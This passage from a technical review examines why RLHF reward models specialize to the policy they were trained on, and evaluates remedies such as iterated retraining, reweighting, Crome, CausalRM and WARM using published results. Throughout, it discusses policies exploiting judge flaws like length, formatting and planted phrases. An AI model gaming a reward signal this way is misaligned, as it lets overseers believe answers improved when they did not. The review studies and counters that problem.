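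The reward models also overestimated how much the RLHF policies had improved, but much of this error came from the test conversations. The predictions were based on a single new answer at the end of a conversation written by other models, while crowdworkers judged conversations in which the tested policies wrote every reply. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations, the predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' preferences.

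### Training against a fixed reward model

Some developers do not collect new comparisons. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant, the RLHF stage uses an existing public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score every answer the policy writes. The prompts come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, but training does not use the dataset's answers or human preferences. A penalty proportional to length discourages long answers, so the policy gains less if the reward model overrates them.

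Scores on stored answers can be a poor guide to choosing training prompts. When the developers scored the existing answers in several preference datasets, the reward model separated preferred from rejected answers most widely on HelpSteer3. But during training it had trouble scoring the policy's own answers to HelpSteer3 prompts consistently. *Rufus-Air* attributes this to the dataset's broad and complex instructions, not to the policy's style. The published results compare the policy before and after RLHF, so they don't show whether a refreshed reward model would have produced a better policy. They also cover only one recipe, so they don't show how common this approach is.

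*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) compares offline, periodic and online RLHF. The reward models in all three start from the same language model and add the same kind of output layer, so their design can't explain a difference between the methods. An experiment like this can isolate the value of fresh comparisons if each method also uses the same prompts and the same number of human choices.

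## Intervention studies: retraining or reweighting the judge for the current policy

If a reward model fails on a new policy because it specialized to the old one, then refitting it to the new policy should help. Researchers have tried this at different levels of expense, from collecting new labels in every round to reweighting the old comparisons. A better policy after refitting is only indirect evidence for specialization, because refitting usually changes something else too, such as how much data the reward model gets or what objective the policy is trained on.

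### New labels in every round

The most direct method, periodically retraining the reward model on newly collected samples, goes back at least to the online version of RLHF described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Later developers also retrained their reward models but did not test what to do with old comparisons once new ones arrived. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a small policy (410 million parameters) and small reward models (70 or 160 million), with labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

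Each experiment had four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy with PPO. In the main comparison, PPO started from the supervised model in every round. The researchers trained the reward model on only the newest round's pairs, all the pairs so far, or a fixed-size sample across rounds.

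All three approaches did much better than a single round. With the first-round reward model, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive under all three approaches. Pooling all the pairs worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling across rounds did slightly better than using only the newest pairs.

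The newest-only result best isolates the effect of fresh answers. The fourth-round reward model had as many comparisons as the first-round one, so quantity can't explain why it performed better. Its training pairs were more useful because they came from a later policy. This is consistent with the first reward model having specialized to its policy's style, but also with the simpler explanation that it had never seen answers like the later policy's. The pooled result is harder to interpret because the pooled set was four times as large by the fourth round.

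A mixture of old and new pairs did at least as well as an equal number of new pairs alone. This is a little surprising, but a policy that restarts each round passes through many of the answers that earlier rounds covered, so the judge has to be accurate on those answers as well as on the current policy's. The difference was also small, and the newest-only condition had four random seeds while the others had eight.

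Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models instead of the data. Averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models trained so far worked about as well as using only the latest one. By the fourth round with the 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score each did almost as well as pooling the data.

Retraining the judge didn't always fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied (falling entropy). Reinforcement learning then has few alternative answers to reinforce, however good the judge is. Starting each round from a weighted average of earlier policies' parameters gave steadier progress, but the worst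 runs still didn't recover.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The researchers tracked overoptimization partly by measuring the maximum mean discrepancy between the distributions of the proxy's and the gold model's scores. This discrepancy is zero when the two distributions match, and it still grew at high KL divergence in every round. It can't replace pairwise accuracy, because two reward models can have the same distribution of scores and still rank the answers differently.

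### Aligning the judge's features

Unlabeled answers from the new policy cost much less than labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses such answers in a method called DIAL, which tries to make the reward model's internal representations of source and target answers similar.

A language model with parameters $\theta$ turns each prompt and answer into an embedding. A reward head learns from the labeled source pairs in the usual way. A second head, the critic $d$, with parameters $\psi$, learns to give source answers higher numbers than target answers, while the language model learns to prevent it:

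$$\min_\theta\max_\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)\big].$$

A penalty stops the critic's output from changing too steeply, so the largest gap the critic can achieve approximates the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the embeddings in one set would have to move to match the other set. If the language model closes this gap, the reward head can no longer use features that occur only in source answers.

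Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound. Let $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ be the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong answer on source and target pairs, let $K$ limit how steeply its score can change, and let $W_1$ be the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of prompts and answers. Then

$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1.$$

DIAL's training shrinks the distance between embeddings of the source and target policies' answers, but those embeddings may have lost the information that separates good answers from bad ones. For example, if both policies write long and short answers equally often and the embedding records only length, the two sets of embeddings already match. If the longer answer is usually better under one policy and worse under the other, the reward model still ranks most of the target's pairs backward. The critic can't detect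 this because it isn't given target labels. DIAL is therefore better suited to handling unfamiliar answers than to correcting a reward model that relies on a feature, such as length, that no longer predicts quality in the same way.

None of the paper's four applications involves a change of policy, and the closest one involves a change of style. The researchers took Reddit answers with known votes and had the language model Gemma-2-9b-it rewrite them in a formal style. They trained reward models on the rewritten answers and tested them on the originals, using 1,000 pairs from each of three forums.

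| Training data | Legal advice | Science | Simple explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten answers | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| Rewritten answers, with DIAL and unlabeled originals | 76% | 65% | 70% |
| Original answers | 77% | 67% | 74% |

The first and last rows differ by 5.7 points on average. This is the drop from training on one language model's rewrites of the answers and then judging the originals. The comparison isolates style unusually well because the questions and votes stay the same, but rewriting can also remove details or correct mistakes that voters responded to. DIAL recovered about three-fifths of the drop without any target labels.

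### Labels without people

Other methods label the new policy's answers automatically. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) started from an ordinary RLHF run with LLaMA-7B, retrained the reward model using the trained policy's answers, and then trained a new policy from the supervised starting model.

One version of their method adds no labels. It treats two answers to the same prompt as two views of the same thing and adds a loss on their internal representations $z_1$ and $z_2$:

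$$\mathcal{L}_M=\mathbb{E}\big[-I(z_1;z_2)+D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(z\mid v_1)\,\|\,p(z\mid v_2)\big)\big].$$

The first term rewards information that the two representations share. The second, a symmetrized KL divergence, penalizes differences between them. Lang and colleagues say that this removes superficial information. However, if one answer is right and the other is wrong, the mistake is also a difference, and the one the reward model most needs to detect. Training on the original human comparisons continues alongside this loss, which presumably keeps the reward model sensitive to such differences.

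The other version creates synthetic preferences. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and a smaller language model groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half the answers, its highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and a random answer from another group becomes the rejected one. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

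| Method | AlpacaFarm, simulated judges | AlpacaFarm, human judges | LLMBar | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the original reward model | 46.8% | 55.1% | 47.5% | 57.5% |
| Retrained without new labels | 49.1% | 56.5% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Retrained with synthetic preferences | 50.2% | 57.4% | 50.5% | 62.5% |

The retrained versions are ahead in every comparison, but only slightly. AlpacaFarm has 805 prompts, so each win rate there has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the largest gain with human judges was 2.3 points.

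The synthetic labels were also poor. They agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the old reward model chose between two answers. The preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so these pairs could teach a reward model to favor longer answers even if it hadn't before. The method also tends to reject open-ended prompts, such as a request for a short biography of a scientist, because the ten answers differ too much to form a large group, so it supplies the fewest new labels for the prompts where style probably matters most.

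A later reimplementation by Ackermann and colleagues had worse results. Synthetic preferences did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings, including summarization with Pythia 1B, a small open language model (57.1% against 62.9%). Their version used a different grouping model and accepted groups of four answers instead of five, so it isn't an exact replication.

### Treating the newer answer as the better one

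*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* gets its labels from the order in which the policies were trained. A policy first learns by DPO from its own answers, as ranked by the current reward model $r_{t-1}$. The old and new versions then answer the same prompts, and the reward model learns to prefer the new version's answer $y_t$ to the old version's $y_{t-1}$ by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_t)-r(x,y_{t-1})\big)\big].$$

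A filter drops a pair if the old reward model scored the new answer lower by more than one standard deviation of the old answers' scores. Pairs with smaller disagreements stay in, since the old reward model may have been wrong about them.

These labels depend on which version wrote an answer, so any change that training made to the policy's style predicts the preferred answer. A reward model could fit many of the pairs just by recognizing the newer version. The labels are also noisy. In a separate test with four rounds of policy training, the reward model scored the new version's answer higher on only 58% to 67% of prompts.

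Even so, the method worked better than keeping the reward model fixed. With it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.2% for repeated DPO with a fixed reward model, although the run with the fixed reward model used more prompts to train its policy. Its answers were also about 13% longer.

The improvement in Mistral-7B when the researchers trained it with the reward models adapted to Llama 3 is harder to square with specialization.

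| Reward model used to train Mistral-7B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.0% | 42.8% |
| Adapted to Llama 3, one iteration | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| Adapted to Llama 3, two iterations | 46.8% | 51.0% |

Adapting the reward model to Llama 3 also made it more useful for training Mistral. If it had mainly learned Llama 3's style, it should have become less useful for Mistral, so it apparently learned more that applies to other policies than is specific to Llama 3.

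That conclusion depends on AlpacaEval 2, which may favor the same styles as the reward model. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the benchmark's reference answers and chose the winners. It was also the judge when the researchers tested the adapted reward models on Llama 3's answers. A stylistic preference common to GPT-4 and the adapted reward model would raise all of these scores. The raw win rate rose by 8.2 points and the length-controlled rate by only 4.8, as we would expect if Mistral had learned to write longer answers. The length correction doesn't adjust for lists or bold text, which *From Lists to Emojis* found that GPT-4 favors.

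RewardBench gives a more independent check. The reward model's average score rose from 84.7 to 87.0 over the two iterations. The whole gain came from reasoning, which rose by 9.3 points, while changes in the other three categories canceled out. A preference for attractive formatting is unlikely to explain a gain in reasoning, so the reward model probably did improve. It is less clear how much it improved at judging ordinary chat answers.

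### Reweighting the old comparisons

The cheapest approach needs no new answers or labels for the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues turned their importance weights, which favor the old pairs that the new policy would be more likely to write, into a procedure called off-policy corrected reward modeling:

1. Train a reward model on labeled pairs from the initial policy $\pi^1$, giving every pair equal weight, and use it to train the policy with PPO for a fixed number of samples.
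2. Calculate each old pair's importance weight for the current policy $\pi^i$, and train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.
3. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, but penalize its KL divergence from $\pi^i$ instead of from $\pi^1$. Reset the optimizer and the value network, which PPO uses to predict rewards.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The KL reference changes in step 3 because the reweighted reward model should be most accurate near the current policy.

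Their two-dimensional toy problem, in which the reward model is too small to fit the whole surface, shows the intended effect. The true reward of a point $a=(a_0,a_1)$ is

$$r(a)=\big|\,\|a\|_2-0.7\,\big|+\sin(4\pi a_0)+\sin(6\pi a_1).$$

The initial policy samples points from a normal distribution centered on the origin, and the weights determine which part of the surface the reward model fits well. After every 200,000 samples, the researchers retrained the reward model with the unflattened weights, which made it more accurate around the current policy. After three iterations, the policy was close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO stagnated. The experiment directly demonstrates the mechanism, but in a problem designed to have it.

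The language-model experiments used about 278,000 pairs from each initial policy, labeled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Each stage lasted 100,000 samples. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
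| Summarization, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others report one run each. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge, with a win rate of 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO. For Pythia 1B, three stages took about 19% longer than an ordinary run. The gains, particularly in summarization, are large for a method that collects no new data.

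### Did the weights cause the improvement?

The weights in the language-model experiments were nearly equal. With $P_1$ and $P_0$ for a pair's probability under the current and initial policies, Ackermann and colleagues used

$$w=\left(\frac{P_1}{\alpha P_0+(1-\alpha)P_1}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \eta=0.001,\quad \alpha=0.9.$$

Without the mixing controlled by $\alpha$, a pair that is $e^{100}$ times as likely under the new policy would have a weight of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. The mixing caps the fraction at 10, so no weight can exceed 1.0023. A pair that is $e^{100}$ times less likely under the new policy still has a weight of about 0.90. A reward model trained with these weights can't differ much from one trained with equal weights, apart from the randomness of training.

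They justify the choice by saying it approximates the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. But their chat answers have 106 tokens, so a pair has 212, and the geometric mean would require a power of 1/212, or about 0.005. That is roughly five times the power they used.

They also tried larger powers in two-stage runs without the mixing.

| Power $\eta$ | Weight at a log-ratio of 100 | Win rate |
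|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | none | 64.4% |

The strength of the correction varies greatly across the four runs, but the win rate shows no corresponding trend. Stronger weighting reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, and these effects might cancel out. A simpler reading is that the improvement over PPO comes from something all four runs share.

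One candidate is the new KL reference. In a separate set of single runs on summarization, the researchers changed parts of the procedure but kept the original reward model.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full three-stage method gained. Each new reference resets the penalty to zero and lets the policy move further from where it started. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also improved PPO, though not as much as the full method. The main PPO runs used a penalty strength of 0.05, but 0.03 was later found to give a higher gold score, so a better-tuned baseline would have narrowed the gap.

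That leaves a difference of 4.2 points between the full method and PPO with the new reference. The win rates for powers of 0.001 and 0.003 differ by about as much, with no obvious reason except chance, so single runs aren't enough to show that the 4.2-point difference is real.

Even if the improvements are real, the weights may not have caused them. The missing control is a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights and keeps all the other changes. The new reward model would learn from the same pairs, but it would probably make some different mistakes because the random choices during training would differ. A policy that had begun to exploit mistakes specific to the first reward model would then stop being rewarded for them. That could improve the policy even if the new reward model were no more accurate on the policy's answers.

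The language-model results show that the whole procedure trains better policies. But the researchers measured the reward model's accuracy on the current policy only in the two-dimensional example, so these results are weak evidence that the original reward model had specialized or that reweighting corrected it.

### The cost of following one policy

Even if refitting works as intended, the judge may specialize again, this time to the new policy. In the earlier two-cue example, the longer answer was better in 90% of policy A's pairs, and the judge fitted to A always chose it. If a policy D padded its weaker answers, so that the longer answer was better in only 10% of its pairs, a judge refitted to D would always choose the shorter answer. It would score 90% on D and 10% on A, and would still ignore quality entirely. Fitting a judge to equal numbers of pairs from A and D would avoid this, as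 mixing A and B did, and give 80% accuracy on both.

Real judges have lost much less accuracy when refitted. When Singh and colleagues continued training Mistral-24B on newer models' answers, its accuracy on older models' answers fell by only 1.7 points. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* reports a similar tradeoff. Training the reward model only on comparisons between the old and new versions slightly lowered its RewardBench score. Training it only on pairs from the first round, labeled by the original reward model, preserved that score, but the resulting policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 points lower on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical prompts, than with the mixed data the researchers used.

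A judge refitted only to the latest policy could also make training cycle. A judge refitted to policy D would reward short answers, the next policy would become terse, and the judge would need refitting again. Wolf and colleagues raise the possibility that repeated RLHF just replaces one form of overoptimization with another. Pooling the comparisons from every round narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold model's but didn't close it.

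## Intervention studies: building judges that work across policies

Refitting a judge takes labels or training time whenever the policy changes, so researchers have also tried to build judges that stay accurate across policies. In the two-cue example, pooling pairs from two policies was enough to achieve this, because a length cue that worked for only one of them lost its influence.

### Answers from several policies

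Pairing two different models' answers can teach a judge to recognize authorship, because the better model wins more often. To see how much accuracy this can give, suppose an answer's quality is its policy's average plus a part that varies from answer to answer, both normally distributed, and that differences between policies account for a share $s$ of the total variance. A judge that recognizes each author, knows the authors' averages and ignores everything else then has an accuracy of

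$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

on pairs from two random policies. That is 75% if $s$ is one half and 67% if $s$ is one quarter. None of this helps during reinforcement learning, when one policy writes both answers. Such a judge could also steer training badly, since a policy could raise its score by copying the phrasing of the strongest model in the dataset without improving its answers.

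Adding more policies doesn't remove the authorship cue, because the number of policies doesn't appear in the formula. Singh and colleagues removed it by taking both answers in each pair from the same policy. Those answers are usually closer in quality, though, so human choices between them are noisier. In principle, same-policy pairs from many policies should work best, because authorship wouldn't predict which answer people prefer and a habit that tracks quality in only a few policies would have little effect on the judge.

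There is little evidence on how much variety helps. Gill and colleagues trained agent judges on two models' attempts, and these did better on a third model than judges trained on one model's attempts. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on a network that tries to reconstruct a prompt from an answer to it. They then checked how often the network reconstructed the prompt better from an original answer than from a rewrite that was longer or more flattering but kept the same facts.

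| Training data for the network | Helpfulness | Mathematics | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 prompts, one answer each | 73% | 94% | 71% | 79.3% |
| 80,000 prompts, one answer each | 75% | 98% | 77% | 83.3% |
| 20,000 prompts, four answers each | 86% | 93% | 84% | 87.7% |

The last two rows use the same number of answers, so that number can't explain the difference between them. For each prompt, three of the four answers in the last row came from DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. But four answers from a single model might have worked as well, since the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having more answers per prompt from the effect of having more models write them. Each subject also had only 100 test pairs. The network doesn't work as a judge either, since it scored 48.7%, about the same as guessing, when it had to tell preferred answers from rejected ones.

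### Crome: rewriting the content and mismatching the question

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, 2025) add synthetic pairs to an existing dataset. Their method, Crome, divides an answer's properties into causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They assume that quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes, and that this relation stays the same whichever model writes the answers, while the correlation between quality and the spurious attributes may change. If the assumption holds, a judge that uses only causal attributes should stay accurate when the policy changes.

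Crome starts from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and builds its training set in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies five causal attributes.
2. For each attribute, it rewrites weaker answers to improve that attribute and stronger answers to damage it, changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the version with the better attribute counts as preferred. These are the causal augmentations.
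3. The researchers take two answers to one question, attach them to an unrelated question, and label the pair a tie. These are the neutral augmentations.
4. They keep the synthetic pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or is unsure about. The final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

For a tied pair whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

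which is smallest when $\Delta=0$. Consider a long and a short answer about pruning roses, both attached to a question about mortgage rates. Neither is any use, so a judge that scores the long one higher must be responding to something other than relevance, and the loss penalizes it.

A judge could satisfy the tie loss and keep its shortcut by giving all irrelevant answers the same low score and favoring longer answers among the relevant ones. Still, every version of Crome that included the neutral pairs beat a version with only the causal pairs.

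Gemini also wrote one answer in every causal pair. If all these rewrites were damaged versions, a judge could learn to mark down Gemini's phrasing. The rewrites include both improved and damaged versions, so authorship doesn't predict which answer is better as long as the two kinds are about equally common. The filter in step 4 could upset that balance.

The table shows the accuracy of judges that are built on Gemma-2-9B and read both answers together. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that uses answers to other questions without targeting particular attributes. reWordBench applies edits such as paraphrases, typos and irrelevant code to RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the reWordBench data because its creators hadn't released it.

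| Judge | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome's reported gain of up to 5.4 points on RewardBench is over RRM, and its gain over the ordinary judge is larger. Crome is slightly less accurate than the ordinary judge on pairs like its training data and much more accurate on other pairs, as would be expected if it no longer relied on a shortcut.

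But the synthetic pairs also pass on some of Gemini's knowledge. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B produced them instead, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the rewriting model's knowledge. The results are consistent with that, but at least half of the original lead on each benchmark depended on which model did the rewriting.

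These accuracy figures don't separate familiar generators from unfamiliar ones. The best-of-$n$ tests involve a new policy, because Gemma-2-9B, which wrote the candidate answers, came out after UltraFeedback. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of comparisons and the ordinary judge's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, Crome won 67% of the time with either 32 or four candidates. If Crome were especially good at resisting rare flaws that appear only in large samples, its share of wins should have grown with the number of candidates. GPT-4 also labeled UltraFeedback, so its verdicts here and the training labels may reflect the same preferences.

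In a safety test with the same policy, increasing the number of candidates from 2 to 32 raised the success rate of harmful requests from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary judge and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. The augmentations made the increase smaller but did not prevent it.

### Causal decomposition: can the prompt be recovered from the answer?

Lu and colleagues use their prompt-reconstructing network to change how a reward model learns. They reason that an answer which addresses the prompt should contain enough information to recover it, whereas flattery and padding add nothing that helps. If $u$ is a sparse representation of the answer and $x$ is an embedding of the prompt, the network's error is

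$$s(u,x)=\lVert Lu+b-x\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ and $b$ are fitted. The researchers freeze the network and add its errors to the usual loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)+k\,\big(s_w-s_l\big)\Big).$$

To achieve the same loss, the reward model has to separate the two scores by more than usual when the preferred answer has the smaller error, and by less when the preferred answer has the larger error. The theory behind the method assumes that style is independent of the prompt. A policy that writes longer answers to harder questions violates this assumption, because the length of its answers depends on the prompt.

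With Gemma-2-9B, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for RRM. Accuracy rose by 7.0 points on reasoning and 5.5 on difficult chat, but fell by 1.7 on ordinary chat and 1.5 on safety. With the 2-billion-parameter version, the method scored 74.5%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model and 75.5% for RRM. The researchers reported RewardBench results for several values of $k$ and used the best one in the main comparison, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

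The best value of $k$ for the larger model was 64,000, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Lu and colleagues prove that the fully trained reward equals the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the reconstruction error. They also switch the extra term off when the preferred answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than 0.005. This affects only about 7% of pairs, so typical differences are probably a few thousandths. At $k=64{,}000$, a difference of 0.001 changes the reward by 64 points, far more than the few points that normally separate two answers. A reward model that had reached the theoretical solution would therefore rank answers almost entirely by reconstruction error, which doesn't distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

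Since the actual model scored 86.8%, training must have stopped well short of that solution. More likely, the extra term would have nearly switched off learning from pairs whose preferred answer had a slightly larger error, while still pushing apart the answers in the other pairs.

The reward model became less sensitive to length, whatever the mechanism. Lu and colleagues wrote longer and shorter versions of the same answers, where a score of 50% would mean no consistent preference. The ordinary model scored 24.6% and the modified one 48.0%. When the modified model chose the best of eight answers on AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, but the raw win rate stayed at 41.0%. None of these tests compares a policy known to be absent from the training data with one that is present.

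### Factored representations

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate quality from style inside the reward model. Their method, CausalRM, converts the network's representation $h$ of a prompt and answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the causal part $z^c$. The non-causal part $z^{nc}$ is supposed to hold everything else, such as length and flattery. Training combines four pressures:

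- The usual preference loss makes $z^c$ useful for ranking answers.
- An information bottleneck penalizes $z^c$ for carrying more information about $h$ than it needs.
- A decoder must reconstruct $h$ from the two parts together, so the model can't just discard information.
- An adversary tries to predict the preference from $z^{nc}$, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

The adversary doesn't necessarily remove style from the reward. If longer answers usually win in the training data, length predicts the preference, so the adversarial loss favors removing length from $z^{nc}$, while the preference loss favors keeping it in $z^c$, the part that determines the reward. The objective doesn't distinguish a cause of quality from a shortcut that predicts quality equally well. With data from a single source policy, only the bottleneck counteracts the shortcut.

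A test with a planted phrase supports this reading. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, so when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones, so it no longer predicted which answer was preferred.

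| Reward model | Accuracy on altered test pairs | Change from ordinary training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| InfoRM (bottleneck only) | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

A judge that always chose the answer with the phrase, and otherwise kept the standard model's original accuracy of 70.6%, would score about 62%. The standard model scored slightly lower. The phrase had almost no effect on CausalRM, but InfoRM avoided most of the drop in accuracy without splitting the representation or using an adversary. The bottleneck therefore seems to account for more of the robustness than the factoring does.

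On other datasets, CausalRM was 2.6 points more accurate than the standard reward model in both mathematics (85.6% against 83.0%) and dialogue (62.3% against 59.7%). It also led by 2.2 and 1.7 points on held-out pairs from its own training datasets, so most of the advantage looks like a general improvement, with perhaps a small extra gain on unfamiliar data. The other datasets differ from the training datasets in their questions and labelers as well as in who wrote the responses.

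In the dialogue experiments, Yang and colleagues trained a policy that was absent from the preference data. They fitted the reward models to Anthropic's comparisons of its own models' answers, then used each reward model to train a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B. On prompts from Anthropic's dataset, another Qwen model preferred the policy trained with CausalRM in 54.8% of comparisons and the one trained with the standard reward model in 12.1%. This is direct evidence that CausalRM was more useful for that policy. It doesn't measure how much accuracy either reward model lost, because Yang and colleagues compared the policies' answers and not the reward models' rankings of them.

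Resistance to a cue that researchers chose in advance doesn't guarantee resistance to whatever a policy discovers during training. InfoRM resisted the planted phrase fairly well in dialogue, but a mathematics policy trained on its scores fell to 48.0% accuracy, from 66.9% before reinforcement learning. With CausalRM, accuracy was 74.0%.

### When style is part of quality

A numbered list is better than a paragraph for someone assembling furniture, and a beginner may only be able to follow a longer explanation. A judge that ignores format and length will disagree with people who have good reasons for their choices. Crome assumes that quality doesn't depend on spurious attributes, but this is true by definition and doesn't help decide which attributes are spurious.

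One reply is to count a stylistic feature as causal when the request makes it relevant. Crome could do this if Gemini included clarity or ease of use among its attributes. But the judge would then depend on Gemini's classification of when a list is helpful, which may favor the styles of certain policies.

Defenders can also accept that style matters and argue that its relation to quality is too unstable to use. In the two-cue example, the judge that used only the quality cue lost ten points of accuracy on policy A but was equally accurate on all three policies. That trade is worthwhile only if the policy will change a lot. Crome lost only about half a point on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, but the benefit is harder to estimate without tests on new policies.

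Changing style alone is also hard in practice. Srivastava and colleagues tried labeling paraphrases as ties, but they point out that a paraphrase can accidentally alter the content. They prefer unrelated questions partly because these require no rewriting. Unrelated questions also leave the judge free to value a list in a relevant answer. This partly answers the objection, but the same freedom could let a length shortcut persist.

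A method that rewards a single property everywhere can go wrong on refusals. A good refusal may say little about the request, so the prompt is harder to recover from it than from a harmful answer. Lu and colleagues therefore switched off their extra term in extreme cases, but safety accuracy still fell.

### Averaging several reward models

Averaging assumes that different reward models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error on an answer has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $M$ models then has an error variance of

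$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.6$, averaging ten models reduces the variance to $0.64\,\sigma^2$, and adding more models cannot reduce it below $0.6\,\sigma^2$. If ten judges all learned from policy A's pairs in the two-cue example, they would all choose the longer answer, and their average would be right on only 30% of policy C's pairs.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with similar performance on held-out data could give very different rewards once a policy's outputs shifted during training. Averaging the models' rewards helped, especially when the models came from separate pretraining runs and not just separate fine-tuning runs, but policies still exploited mistakes that all the models made.

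Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, so Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the models' weights into a single network. This works only if all the models start from the same pretrained network, because otherwise their weights don't correspond. The method therefore can't use the separate pretraining runs that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. The models in WARM differ in the order of their training data, in settings such as learning rate, and sometimes in the fine-tuning checkpoint they start from.

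The paper uses a simplified theoretical model in which each training run learns to use feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. Averaging many reward models' scores gives the feature influence proportional to $p_j$, while averaging their weights gives it influence proportional to $p_j^2$. A feature that one run in ten learns therefore keeps a tenth of its influence under score averaging and a hundredth under weight averaging. This explains why weight averaging is less affected by randomly mislabeled pairs, which different runs memorize in different ways.

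The same formula implies that weight averaging can increase the relative influence of shortcuts that are easy to learn. Suppose 90% of runs learn to use length and 60% learn to check facts. All else being equal, score averaging gives length 1.5 times the influence of fact-checking, and weight averaging gives it 2.25 times. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on summary length, WARM probably will too. They suggest that other methods, such as penalties that enforce invariance, may be necessary.

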